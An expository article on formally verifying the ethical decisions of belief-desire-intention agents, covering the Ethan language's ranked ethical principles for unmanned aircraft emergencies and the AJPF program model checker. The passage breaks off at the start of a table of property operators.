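# Model checking the ethical choices of BDI agent programs

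## BDI agents and model checking

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that decides what to do from explicit records of what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Model checking automatically searches all possible runs of a system for one that violates a stated requirement. A group around the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, first at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester, was already model checking BDI agents by 2012 and has extended that work to ethical choices since 2013. The group writes BDI agents that command aircraft or robots and rank their options on ethical grounds, then uses a model checker to check whether the agents always follow the ranking.

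One of their earliest cases shows why such a check is useful. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes three flight emergencies that the team developed after talking to a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail, and a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the manoeuvring area on the right. Every option breaks some rule that the aircraft ought to follow. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and injuring the person, and going straight leads towards the manned aircraft.

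Turning left looks like the least bad choice, but how could the manufacturer, or the regulator who must approve the aircraft, know before it flies that it will turn left? Regulators do not ask this about human pilots. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information and abilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and the analysis stops there. Nobody can examine a pilot's intentions one by one, but this is possible for a program if its designers wrote it in a form that exposes its reasons, such as the BDI model.

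### Beliefs, plans and the reasoning cycle

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the BDI model to Michael Bratman's philosophical account of human beings as planners. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave this account a formal logic, and programmers created a family of languages for it. An early application was OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff (1995) described it.

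In a BDI program, beliefs, desires and intentions are ordinary data. A belief is a logical formula in the agent's memory, such as `flightPhase(lineup)`, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's goals, which may conflict. Intentions are the goals the agent is actively pursuing, together with the remaining steps for each, and they must be consistent. Information from outside arrives as percepts, which may become beliefs.

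What connects all this to behaviour is the plan, a recipe in three parts. Its trigger is the event that brings it into consideration, usually a new goal or a new belief. Its guard is a condition that must hold before the agent may use it, and its body lists the steps to take. In most BDI languages a programmer writes the plans in advance. One of the plans of the unmanned aircraft, lightly tidied, looks like this:

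```
+!missionComplete : {B polled(veh), B all_well, B route(R)} <- enactRoute(R)
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, and `+!` marks the arrival of a goal, here completing the mission. The guard is in braces, where `B` means "the agent believes". The body follows the arrow. The plan means that when the agent takes on this goal and believes that it has polled the vehicle's sensors, that all is well and that it has a route R, it should have the vehicle follow R.

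A BDI agent uses its plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini et al., 2026) divides this loop into sensing, deliberating and acting. Suppose the aircraft's route planner has just produced a route for a normal take-off. The route reaches the agent as a percept, and the agent adds a matching belief. It then takes up the outstanding goal, searches its library for plans whose trigger fits and whose guard holds, and finds the plan above, with R standing for the new route. It places the plan's body on an intention. Finally, it executes one step, which here sends the route to the systems that steer the aircraft, and the loop starts again.

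Another rule in the program lets the agent conclude `all_well` only as long as it has no belief that the brakes have failed. Once it believes they have failed, the plan's guard is false, so the plan no longer applies, and neither do the other plans for an ordinary take-off. Dennis and colleagues' agent, which is written in an experimental language named Ethan, then requests emergency routes from a planner and has to choose one.

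The basic BDI cycle does not distinguish better plans from worse ones. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017), a technical definition of the BDI language from which Ethan derives, splits the cycle into six stages. One stage collects all the plans that apply, and the next selects one, by default the first on the list. The definition lets an application replace this selection rule with its own, which can rank the plans ethically.

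Gwendolen is one of several BDI languages. Most of them descend from AgentSpeak, and the best known of these is Jason. GOAL is also widely used in academia. *Gwendolen* (Dennis and Farwer, 2008) introduced the language specifically for use with a model checker. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) documents a toolkit that can check programs in Gwendolen, in a variant of it for vehicles and robots, and in GOAL. The design of BDI languages is still changing. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), for example, describes a reasoning cycle in which a plan can contain smaller plans that respond to new beliefs while the larger plan is running.

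### The agent decides and other software steers

Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe these aircraft systems as having a layered design, which engineers call a hybrid architecture. The bottom layer is the hardware, with its sensors and engines. Above it, conventional controllers such as an autopilot make continuous small corrections. The BDI agent is the top layer and makes the occasional large decision. Once it has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent acts again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

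This division makes it possible to check the decisions on their own, because the layers pose very different mathematical problems. An autopilot responds to speeds and angles that vary smoothly, so it may meet infinitely many situations. The agent rarely sees such numbers. For example, a lower layer monitors the fuel level and sends the agent a single yes-or-no percept of whether it has fallen below some threshold. Ten such percepts allow 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily go through, though a person would find it tedious. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore propose analysing each layer differently, using formal verification for the agent, mathematics and simulation for the controllers, and trials in real surroundings for the hardware.

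Checking the agent alone covers only what it chooses given its beliefs, not what then happens in the world. For example, nobody can prove that a satellite will never leave its required path, since a broken fuel line might knock it off. But a check can establish that whenever the agent believes the satellite is off the path, it forms an intention to return. Similarly, the safety requirement is that the agent never intends anything it believes will lead to a bad outcome.

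Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this narrower target on two grounds. First, no model of the real world is exact, so a guarantee about outcomes would rest on an inexact model. Second, people judge one another in much the same way. A person who takes all the available information into account and competently makes the safest decision has behaved safely, even if it turns out badly. The second argument seems weaker for machines than for people. An aircraft's maker is responsible for its sensors as well as its decisions, and an agent that never receives a percept about the person on the manoeuvring area could turn right and still satisfy every requirement on its choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge this gap and say that the accuracy of the agent's beliefs needs a separate analysis.

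The separation also gives designers a reason to keep machine learning out of the top layer. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to symbolic components, such as BDI agents, so that they can be verified. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) follow that advice in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a design for robots at nuclear sites in which learned components do narrower jobs such as classifying images. Much current research instead builds learned models, including large language models, into BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year that do this, and their survey finds the models used for beliefs, desires, intentions and actions. The checkable core is unchanged if a learned component only produces percepts, but not if it selects the plans, because that is the decision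 the check is meant to cover.

### Searching every run

To see what a model checker does, it helps to start with a program much smaller than any agent. A state is a snapshot of everything in a program's memory at one moment, and a run is the sequence of states that the program goes through. If chance or outside input can push the program one way or another, it has several possible runs. Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a tutorial from 2015, use a program that picks a whole number x at random from 1 to 4. For as long as x differs from 2, the program adds one if x is smaller than 2 and subtracts one if it is larger. It has four states, one for each value of x, and four runs:

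- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

A property is a statement that every run must satisfy. Here the property might be that x eventually equals 2. A glance at the list confirms it, but a real program has far too many runs to list, so a model checker turns the question around. It takes the opposite of the property, that x always differs from 2, and hunts for a run that fits. For a system S and a property φ, the property holds if

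runs(S) ∩ runs(¬φ) = ∅

which means that no run of the system is also a run on which φ fails. In the toy program no run avoids 2 for ever, so the property holds.

Suppose the programmer had left out the line that subtracts. A run that starts at 3 would then stay at 3 forever. The checker would return to a state it had already visited, find that x had never been 2, and report the run 3, 3, 3, … as a counterexample. Because the checker can recognise loops, a finite search can settle a question about runs that never end. The counterexample also shows the programmer a specific way for the program to go wrong, which a tester who happened to draw only 1 and 2 would have missed.

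Researchers write these properties in temporal logic, which gives "always" and "eventually" exact meanings. "Always", written □, means at every moment of the run from now on. "Eventually", written ◇, means at some moment, now or later. The property of the toy program is ◇(x = 2), and its negation is □(x ≠ 2). The two symbols can be combined, so ◇□(x = 2) means that x reaches the value 2 at some point and then keeps it.

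For agents the notation needs one more ingredient. B φ means that the agent believes φ, and it is true whenever φ is among the agent's beliefs or follows from them by the agent's own rules. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give an example with a robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The arrow stands for "if … then" and ∨ for "or". The formula means that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. The property still holds if the robot is mistaken, for instance because a survivor lies under rubble, out of reach of its sensors. It concerns the robot's grounds for leaving, which are all that its program can control.

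Such searches find faults that few people would think to look for. When Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to verify that their satellite would always eventually return to its path, the check failed. If a message asking the satellite to move elsewhere arrived while it was still recovering from a fault, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. A BDI agent may pursue several intentions at the same time, and a conflict between them may appear only under one particular timing of events.

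Testing can miss such a case because it checks the system only in the chosen or random situations that the tester runs. However, it can be applied to the whole system, including its sensors and surroundings, where an exhaustive search would be impractical. When tests are simulated, the simulated agent may also differ from the one that is deployed. Baiardi and colleagues complain that developers often have to write a BDI agent twice, once for the simulator and once for real use. They connected a BDI language to a simulator so that the same code runs in simulation and in real use, and tried it on a group of drones that had to coordinate. Even then, the results depended on how much detail the simulator used to reproduce the reasoning cycle, and some settings gave misleading results.

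Proof is at the other extreme. The verifier describes the system as a logical formula and derives the property from it step by step. A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, but someone must first express the system in logic, and the derivation needs deductive tools that can handle the combination of time, belief and whatever else the description contains.

Model checking needs no derivation, but in its traditional form it does need a model, a simplified description of the system in the checker's own language. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled a basic control system for an unmanned aircraft by hand and used SPIN, an established model checker, to check it against a selection of the British Rules of the Air. The result holds for the model, but whether it also holds for the aircraft's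 software depends on how accurately the model describes that software. A mistake in the translation could hide a real fault or show one that the software doesn't have.

Program model checking removes that step by executing the program itself along all its possible branches. Most of the work on ethical agents uses one such tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which examines the same code that the agent will later run. The checking is done before the agent goes into service, so it adds no computation while the agent is running. Fisher and Dennis reported in 2015 that checks in AJPF took minutes or hours, while SPIN and similar tools, which work on models, took seconds.

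### Where the ethics comes from

The philosopher James Moor sorted computer systems into four classes, which Dennis and Fisher (2024) apply to their own work in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. Some systems merely have an ethical impact, like a fitness tracker that improves its users' health. An implicitly ethical system makes ethical decisions because its designers built it to, but its decision procedure doesn't refer to what is right. An explicitly ethical system weighs right and wrong when it decides. A full moral agent can decide for itself what counts as right. Humans are full moral agents, but according to Dennis and Fisher, most experts think that no existing computer system is one to any meaningful extent.

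Implicit ethics is the safer engineering choice wherever it suffices. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a 2018 survey, Dennis and Slavkovik argue that designers can evaluate an implicitly ethical agent's moral choices while building it and give assurances about them. They see explicit ethics as the only option when the agent's surroundings are too unpredictable or complex for that. The unmanned aircraft of 2013 uses both. Its ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air, which the program follows without reasoning about their purpose. In another of the three emergencies, an intruder approaches head-on. The agent turns the aircraft right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then has no lawful plan left, so it starts to compare the remaining options by the ethical principles each would violate, and at that point it becomes an explicitly ethical system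 in Moor's sense.

Designers can give a machine its principles in two main ways. In a top-down approach, they program it to apply a moral theory or a list of principles. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of good and bad choices. Some designs mix the two, for instance by having the machine learn how good or bad various outcomes are and then use a programmed rule to make the final decision. The aircraft and robot studies are mostly top-down, in large part because programmed rules can be verified with methods that computer scientists have developed over decades for symbolic programs. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher judged that formal verification of purely learned ethics might still be out of reach. They saw hope for systems that learn explicit rules, since a checker can examine those rules like any others.

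In the top-down approach, people are clearly responsible for the agent's principles. Dennis and colleagues describe their agent as choosing its actions autonomously but following ethics that people construct for it. Because such a system is not a full moral agent, Dennis and Fisher hold whoever develops or deploys it responsible for making sure that it reasons ethically. That responsibility includes judgements on which reasonable people could disagree. In the failed-brakes example, the agent turns left because its designers ranked the principles so that colliding with the manned aircraft is worse than hitting the person on foot, and both are worse than breaking the runway lights.

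## Writing ethical principles so that an agent can rank its plans

The agent does not use the ranking that turns the aircraft left during an ordinary flight. Dennis and colleagues, who designed the Ethan language in 2013, assume the plans in the agent's library are already ethical because formal checks have shown that they obey the Rules of the Air. The agent consults its ethical principles only when no plan in the library applies, or when it has tried the applicable plans and they have failed.

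### When the ordinary plans run out

If the brakes fail, none of the take-off plans apply. A plan that applies but doesn't work is harder to deal with, because a basic BDI agent could keep selecting it. Ethan therefore records each plan the agent uses, along with the values of the plan's variables and the goal the agent was pursuing. The agent can't select that plan again while it is pursuing the same goal.

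When the list is empty, the agent sends the current goal and the ethical principles that matter in the present situation to an external planner, a separate program that works out new plans. The planner sends back a set of plans, each labelled with the principles it risks violating. The agent adds these plans to its library, compares their labels and carries out the most ethical one. If that plan fails too, the agent tries the next best. In the oncoming aircraft example, the planner's best plan is a turn to the left, and when the intruder matches that turn as well, the agent heads back to base.

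The planner receives the principles at stake but not the agent's ranking of them. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the whole ranking and letting it return the single best plan, but decided against this because there may be cases where the agent should keep its ranking private. Comparing the plans inside the agent also helps with verification, because a model checker can examine the comparison there.

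However, the labels come from outside the agent, which does not check them. In the 2013 experiments, the team wrote the plans and labels for each emergency by hand instead of building a general planner. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the work, accordingly claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". A planner that overlooked the person beside the runway could give the agent false beliefs, just as a faulty sensor could.

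The later paper *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) adds ethical rules, with preferences among them, to an ordinary planning problem. It translates them into soft goals, which a planner tries to meet but may give up. A general-purpose planner can then take the rules into account while it searches for a plan, though people still have to write them.

### Ranking plans instead of forbidding them

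An older design simply forbids unethical actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the field generally credits Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin's ethical governor, from 2009, sits between the software that proposes an autonomous weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It turns the available evidence about the target and its surroundings into logical statements, then tests the proposed strike against prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, and against obligations from the rules of engagement. The governor vetoes the strike if it violates any prohibition or if no obligation calls for it. Otherwise, the governor looks for the weapon, aiming pattern and release position that would neutralise the target with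 the least collateral damage. Arkin later adapted the idea to healthcare, in a governor that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers and steps in with words or gestures.

A veto works for the weapon because the weapon can always hold its fire. The aircraft with failed brakes has no such fallback, since all three of its plans involve a violation. A governor that rejected them all would leave the aircraft rolling towards the manned aircraft ahead, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

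Dennis and colleagues treat ethical principles as soft constraints, which the agent may violate if it has no better option. They contrast this with the philosopher Turilli's argument that a machine's rules must block a wrong action before it happens, because a machine, unlike a person, is insensitive to punishment. Ethan keeps part of Turilli's idea, since the agent does its ethical reasoning before it acts, but its rules do not block every action that violates them.

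Both designs have successors. *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for verifying ethical properties throughout the development of an AI system, describes work by Ghosh and Smith that classifies an unmanned aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then model checks the aircraft's behaviour. This classification is easy to state and check, but by itself it gives no way to choose when every available action is forbidden, the case for which Dennis and colleagues designed Ethan.

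Ethan's ranked principles also resemble the contrary-to-duty obligations studied in deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. A contrary-to-duty obligation arises only when an agent has violated another duty. For example, an aircraft might have a duty not to hit the runway lights, and a duty to report the damage if it does. In Ethan, by contrast, all the principles apply at the same time. If two plans endanger people equally, an Ethan agent can therefore choose the one that doesn't also needlessly wreck the aircraft.

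### From general principles to a ranked policy

In the formal definitions, which Dennis and Fisher restated in 2024, an ethical principle is a statement φ, and the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or to allow it to become false. Because allowing counts, the aircraft can violate a principle simply by staying on course. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles and an ordering of them by how grave it is to violate each. The ordering must be total, so for any two principles, either one is graver to violate or they are equally grave. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, so that a harmless plan can be ranked, ahead of every plan that does some wrong.

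People find it fairly easy to state principles in general terms. Dennis and colleagues start with four, for an aircraft that operates only in civilian settings. From the gravest to violate to the mildest, they are:

- do not harm people
- do not harm animals
- do not damage yourself
- do not damage property

An agent cannot apply such principles until it knows what would violate them where it is. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground, but it is probably harmless in the air. The designers therefore write concrete principles for each context, which in this system is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. Each entry in the concrete policy has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ the concrete principle and i its rank. For lining up on the runway, the policy contains:

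- E(lineup, do not damage own aircraft, 1)
- E(lineup, do not collide with airport hardware, 2)
- E(lineup, do not collide with people, 3)
- E(lineup, do not collide with manned aircraft, 4)

The program stores only the concrete entries. The designers derive these from the general principles themselves, and the code does not record how. In the published example, the entries are not fully consistent with the principles. The general policy ranks damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the line-up policy ranks hitting the runway lights as worse than damaging the aircraft. This makes no difference when the brakes fail, because turning left risks both. It would matter if the agent had to choose between a plan that risked only the lights and one that risked only the aircraft.

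The program listing in the same paper numbers the four line-up principles in reverse, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for the manned aircraft. If the agent treated higher numbers as more serious, as it does in the rest of the paper, it would go straight on. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, so the error is probably only in the listing's notation. In a real policy, however, the same error would reverse the agent's ethical priorities, even though each line of the program would look reasonable.

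Writing concrete principles for every context is also slow. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a large language model to write the first draft. A user supplies a planning problem and some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and the model proposes concrete rules and explains each one. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature in them from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user checks, and an ordinary planner penalizes violations. In an earlier evaluation of the method with an open model from DeepSeek, 82.2% of attempts to generate code succeeded. Zhong and colleagues call such results promising but not exceptional, and the system depends on people to catch errors. People also decide how important each principle is, as they do in Ethan.

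### How the agent compares two plans

Dennis and colleagues want the agent to prefer plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity", where gravity takes priority. To compare two plans, the agent counts how many principles of the highest rank each plan risks violating. The plan that risks fewer violations is more ethical. If the counts are equal, the agent goes down one rank and counts again.

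In symbols, let n_k(p) be the number of principles of rank k that plan p risks violating. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if there is a rank i such that

n_i(p) < n_i(q), and n_k(p) = n_k(q) for every k > i.

If the two plans have the same number of violations at every rank, they are equally ethical, and the definition does not determine which one the agent should take.

The 2013 paper states this in two clauses, and the first contains a slip. It is evidently meant to make plan p more ethical than plan q whenever q violates a principle graver than any that p violates. As printed, it compares q's violations with q's own, and the condition can never hold because no principle is graver than itself. The slip is harmless because the second clause, which counts violations, already covers this case. If q's worst violation is graver than any of p's, then p has no violations at that rank or above,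 so the second clause makes p the more ethical plan.

Dennis later summarised the order in a way that fits this reading, in the 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. Dennis sets aside the principles that both plans violate and calls a plan worse if its gravest remaining violation is more serious. If the gravest violations are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse. This is slightly looser than the definition, because it counts all the violations together at the last step. Suppose that plans A and B each violate a different principle of rank 4, and that A also violates two principles of rank 1 while B also violates one of rank 2. Plan A is worse under the summary because it has more violations, but plan B is worse under the definition because its extra violation is more serious. The two versions can give different rankings only if some principles share a rank.

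The table shows how the definition applies to two of the three emergencies. In the low-fuel case, the aircraft must land but cannot find a safe site. The planner offers an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it.

| Emergency | Plan | Ranks of the principles at risk | Sum of the ranks | Place in the plan order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed brakes | Turn left | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
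| Failed brakes | Turn right | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Failed brakes | Go straight on | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Low fuel | Land on the empty road | 4, 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Low fuel | Land in the field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Low fuel | Land in the field with people | 5, 2 | 7 | 3 |

When the brakes have failed, the gravest violation in each plan is enough to rank the plans. Going straight on is the worst plan because it is the only one with a violation of rank 4. Turning right is the next worst because it is the only remaining plan with a violation of rank 3. An agent that only counted violations would go straight on, because that violates one principle while each of the turns violates two.

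In the low-fuel case, the agent first rules out the field with people, because colliding with people has rank 5 in this policy. The other two plans both risk damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. At that rank, only the field with power lines risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the agent lands on the road.

Adding up the ranks would lead to the same choice in both emergencies, but it can go badly wrong. If there were no road within reach, an agent that minimised the sum would land in the field with people, which totals 7, rather than the field with power lines, which totals 10. Under Ethan's plan order, it would land in the field with power lines. The sum fails because ranks show only which of two violations is graver, not by how much. Addition would give the same result as the plan order if the numbers grew fast enough. With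 weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for ranks 1 to 5, the road totals 10, the power lines 15 and the people 18. Doubling works as long as no two principles share a rank, because each weight is then larger than the sum of all lower weights.

Some BDI systems already made comparisons of this kind before 2013. Dennis and colleagues mention one that added up the desires each plan would satisfy, without ranking the desires, and another that ranked the agent's goals and selected plans much as Ethan does. They believed that nobody had applied the technique to ethics before. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) order plans in nearly the same way in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*. They sort values into levels and compare plans by how many values they satisfy at each level, starting with the most important. They write the values in temporal logic, so a value can refer to the course of a whole plan, such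 as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

### What the plan order leaves out

Ethan considers only whether a plan puts a principle at risk. Dennis and colleagues state that they do not consider the degree of a violation. A field with one person walking a dog therefore gets the same label as a field with a crowded market, and the agent ranks landing in one as no worse than landing in the other. Designers can reduce the problem by splitting a principle into several, as the line-up policy already does with separate entries for colliding with people and colliding with a manned aircraft. But each split adds an entry that somebody has to rank. In a shorter version of their paper, Grandi and colleagues liken their order to Ethan's and acknowledge a similar difficulty with values that a plan satisfies only to some degree.

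In 2018, Dennis and Fisher acknowledged that nobody yet understood how much information about severity and uncertainty a principle needs to include, and said that the question was partly philosophical. They proposed separating the assessment of options from their ranking. Several programs would each assess the options in one respect, such as safety or politeness, and pass their findings to an arbiter, which would make the ethical comparison. The findings could include how severe a harm would be, how certain it is and how many people it would affect. This would give the arbiter more useful information than Ethan's labels, but would also require a more complicated rule for comparing plans. Dennis and Fisher did not claim that the design solved any of these problems.

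Probability is perhaps the more serious omission. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that Ethan's framework does not account for how likely outcomes are. Its labels list the principles that a plan risks violating, so whoever writes the planner must decide how large a risk to include. If any chance is enough, nearly every emergency landing risks hurting somebody, so all the plans would tie at the highest rank and some minor principle would decide between them. If the planner ignores risks below a threshold, a risk just under it has no effect on the ranking. Drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Kolker and colleagues describe the same dilemma for moral rules in general. A rule against any chance of a violation is too restrictive to live by, and the right threshold is debatable.

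A plan order that ignores probability can favour the plan more likely to lead to a death. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 16%. He could instead take insulin from his neighbour Carla without her permission. There is then a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Suppose an Ethan policy ranks letting somebody die as graver than stealing. Both plans risk a death, and taking the insulin is also theft, so the policy ranks waiting higher, even though the chance of at least one death is 84% if Hal waits and 40% if he takes the insulin.

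Kolker and colleagues propose checking, for each possible outcome, whether somebody could then fairly criticise the decision. If Hal waits and dies, the decision can be criticised because taking the insulin might have avoided the death and was less likely to cause one. Taking it would be open to criticism under a moral theory that forbids theft, and designers can rank one theory above another. The method then selects the action least likely to end in an outcome open to criticism. It handles the risks much better than Ethan's order, but it needs a probability for every outcome, and an aircraft whose brakes have just failed may have no good way to obtain one.

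Under the plan order, small violations also never outweigh a single grave one, however many there are. This protects the people in the field. Kolker and colleagues argue for it by pointing out that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuitions. The argument is strongest when the ranks are far apart in seriousness and weaker for neighbouring ranks. Under the low-fuel policy, for example, the agent would rather hit objects on the ground, break the low-flying rule and wreck itself than risk even slight damage to critical infrastructure. Designers who find this unreasonable can give two principles the same rank, so that the number of violations matters. But the policy then treats the two principles as exactly equal and cannot express that one is somewhat worse than the other. Dennis and colleagues considered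 the order sufficient for the time being and a fuller treatment of preferences outside the scope of their work.

Finally, the order needs a single ranking of all the principles that might be at stake. Ethan gets one by assuming that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. Dennis and colleagues show how the order fails without the second assumption. Suppose two contexts overlap. In one, φ₁ has rank 1 and φ₂ has rank 2, and in the other, φ₁ has rank 1 and φ₃ has rank 2. Both φ₂ and φ₃ are graver than φ₁, but neither policy compares them with each other, and their ranks can't be compared because they come from separate rankings. An agent that must violate either φ₂ or φ₃ therefore cannot tell which is worse. Dennis and colleagues expected that the plan order could be extended to handle such gaps and conflicts between policies, but they left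 this for later.

They suggested that each context the designers have not foreseen could have its own agent. On entering an unfamiliar context, the aircraft would send that agent its general principles, and the agent would reply with the concrete actions that would violate them there. The aircraft would not share its ranking. The two agents would need a shared understanding of what the general principles mean, which is hard to achieve for a principle as broad as "do not harm people". The group's later work on policies that change with the context instead used rules that the designers write in advance.

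## Running the agent against every input it might receive

A sensible ranking of principles does not guarantee sensible choices, because the program that applies the ranking may contain mistakes. Even a very small program can. In the keynote paper *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which shares its title with the 2013 article, Dennis describes a robot whose agent has only two plans. One stops the robot if the agent believes there is an obstacle, and the other follows the path if the agent believes there is a path. Only two percepts can reach the agent, `obstacle` and `path`, and each is either present or absent. This gives four branches:

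```
start
 ├── neither percept ...... no plan applies ........ do nothing
 ├── path only ............ "follow" applies ....... follow the path
 ├── obstacle only ........ "stop" applies ......... stop
 └── obstacle and path .... both plans apply ....... depends on priority
```

The requirement is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The first three branches satisfy it no matter how the programmer orders the plans. On the fourth, the agent stops if the stop plan has priority, but drives on towards the obstacle if the follow plan does. Dennis reports that the group's checks typically find errors of this kind, in which an agent behaves wrongly when several things happen at once.

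A person can check four branches by hand, but the robot receives new percepts after every action, so ten successive decisions allow 4^10 = 1,048,576 input sequences. A useful agent has more than two percepts, which makes the number even larger.

### The software that runs the agent

The group had earlier checked BDI programs written in one language, AgentSpeak, by translating them into the input language of a model checker. The translation was tedious and error-prone, and each additional language would have needed its own. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) replaced this approach in *Model checking agent programming languages* with a framework called MCAPL. Its Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) helps programmers write Java interpreters for BDI languages. Its model checker, AJPF, runs those interpreters and searches through everything the agent could do.

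An interpreter is a program that runs another program step by step. The AIL supplies the parts that most BDI interpreters need, such as data structures for beliefs, plans and intentions, and ready-made rules for steps such as perceiving or selecting a plan. To support a new language, a programmer arranges these rules into the language's reasoning cycle and adds any that are missing. This took about two weeks for GOAL and one week for SAAPL.

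Java programs run on a virtual machine, which is software that executes their instructions. Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker from NASA, replaces the usual virtual machine with one that records the choices in a run and can go back to them. AJPF extends JPF with beliefs, goals and the other concepts of BDI agents. During a check, the agent program runs in its interpreter, the interpreter runs on JPF's virtual machine, and that machine runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. These layers make AJPF slow.

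AJPF executes the agent's own code, but the result also depends on the interpreter. Dennis and colleagues had not proved that their interpreters match the formal definitions of the languages, a task they considered significant and outside the scope of their work. A GOAL program that passes in AJPF might therefore behave differently on a robot that uses another GOAL interpreter. The problem is smaller for Gwendolen, which the group developed alongside the AIL, as long as the robot runs the same interpreter that was used in the check.

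Supporting many languages does not seem to have made the searches larger. In one comparison, two robots had to collect and burn rubbish on a grid. An older system, also based on JPF but specific to AgentSpeak, explored 236,946 states to check one property of the robots, while AJPF explored 23,655. JPF had changed in the meantime, which may explain part of the reduction. The public distribution of MCAPL now also contains an ethical variant of Gwendolen and an ethical governor.

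### Following one search

A run can branch when the environment could respond in several ways, or when several agents are ready to act and the scheduler must pick one. The manual by Dennis includes the log of a small search with both kinds of branching. One agent holds a block and the other holds a flag, and each puts down what it is holding. The agent with the flag then performs an action with a random outcome. JPF numbers the states as it finds them, and the search begins like this:

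```
0 ── 1 ── 2 ── 3 ─┬─ 4 ─┬─ 5 ─┬─ 6
                  │     │     └─ 7
                  │     └─ 8 ─┬─ 6 (already known)
                  │           └─ 7 (already known)
                  └─ 9 ── ...
```

JPF first runs the program forward from state 0, taking the first alternative at every choice, until the branch ends at state 6. It then backtracks to state 5, restoring the program's memory to what it was at that point, and takes the other alternative. This leads to state 7, where the branch ends again. State 5 has no alternatives left, so JPF backtracks to state 4 and lets the other agent go first. The result is a new state, 8, but its two continuations lead back to states 6 and 7. JPF has already explored those states, so it doesn't continue from them.

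JPF returns to state 3 and tries the other outcome of the random action. The second block, which was visible the first time, is now hidden, and this gives state 9. The search continues until no state has an untried alternative. By then it has found 31 states and reached an already visited state 32 times, and no branch has gone deeper than seven steps.

Because JPF detects states it has already visited, the search can stay small even when the runs are long. Suppose the robot with two percepts stores only its current percepts and its last action. There are four combinations of percepts and three possibilities for the last action (none, stop or follow), so the agent can be in at most 12 situations each time it makes a decision. The million sequences of ten inputs lead only to these 12 situations, and so do the sequences of a thousand inputs.

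This only works if JPF treats situations as the same when they differ only in ways that don't matter to the agent. If the interpreter counted its reasoning cycles, for example, every state would look new, and JPF might never detect a return to an earlier one. Programmers can therefore mark such data for JPF to ignore. They can also mark sections of code as atomic, so that JPF doesn't look for branches inside them. The AIL does this for the start-up phase, where the order of the internal steps doesn't affect what the agents later decide. Both methods rely on the programmer's judgement. If a programmer told JPF to ignore a variable that affects the agent's choices, JPF could treat two different situations as one and skip the branch with the fault.

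### What a property can mention

Properties in AJPF combine temporal logic with operators that describe the agent's internal state. The table lists these operators with examples Dennis uses for two rescue agents, one a medic and the other a lifter that removes rubble.

| Operator | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|
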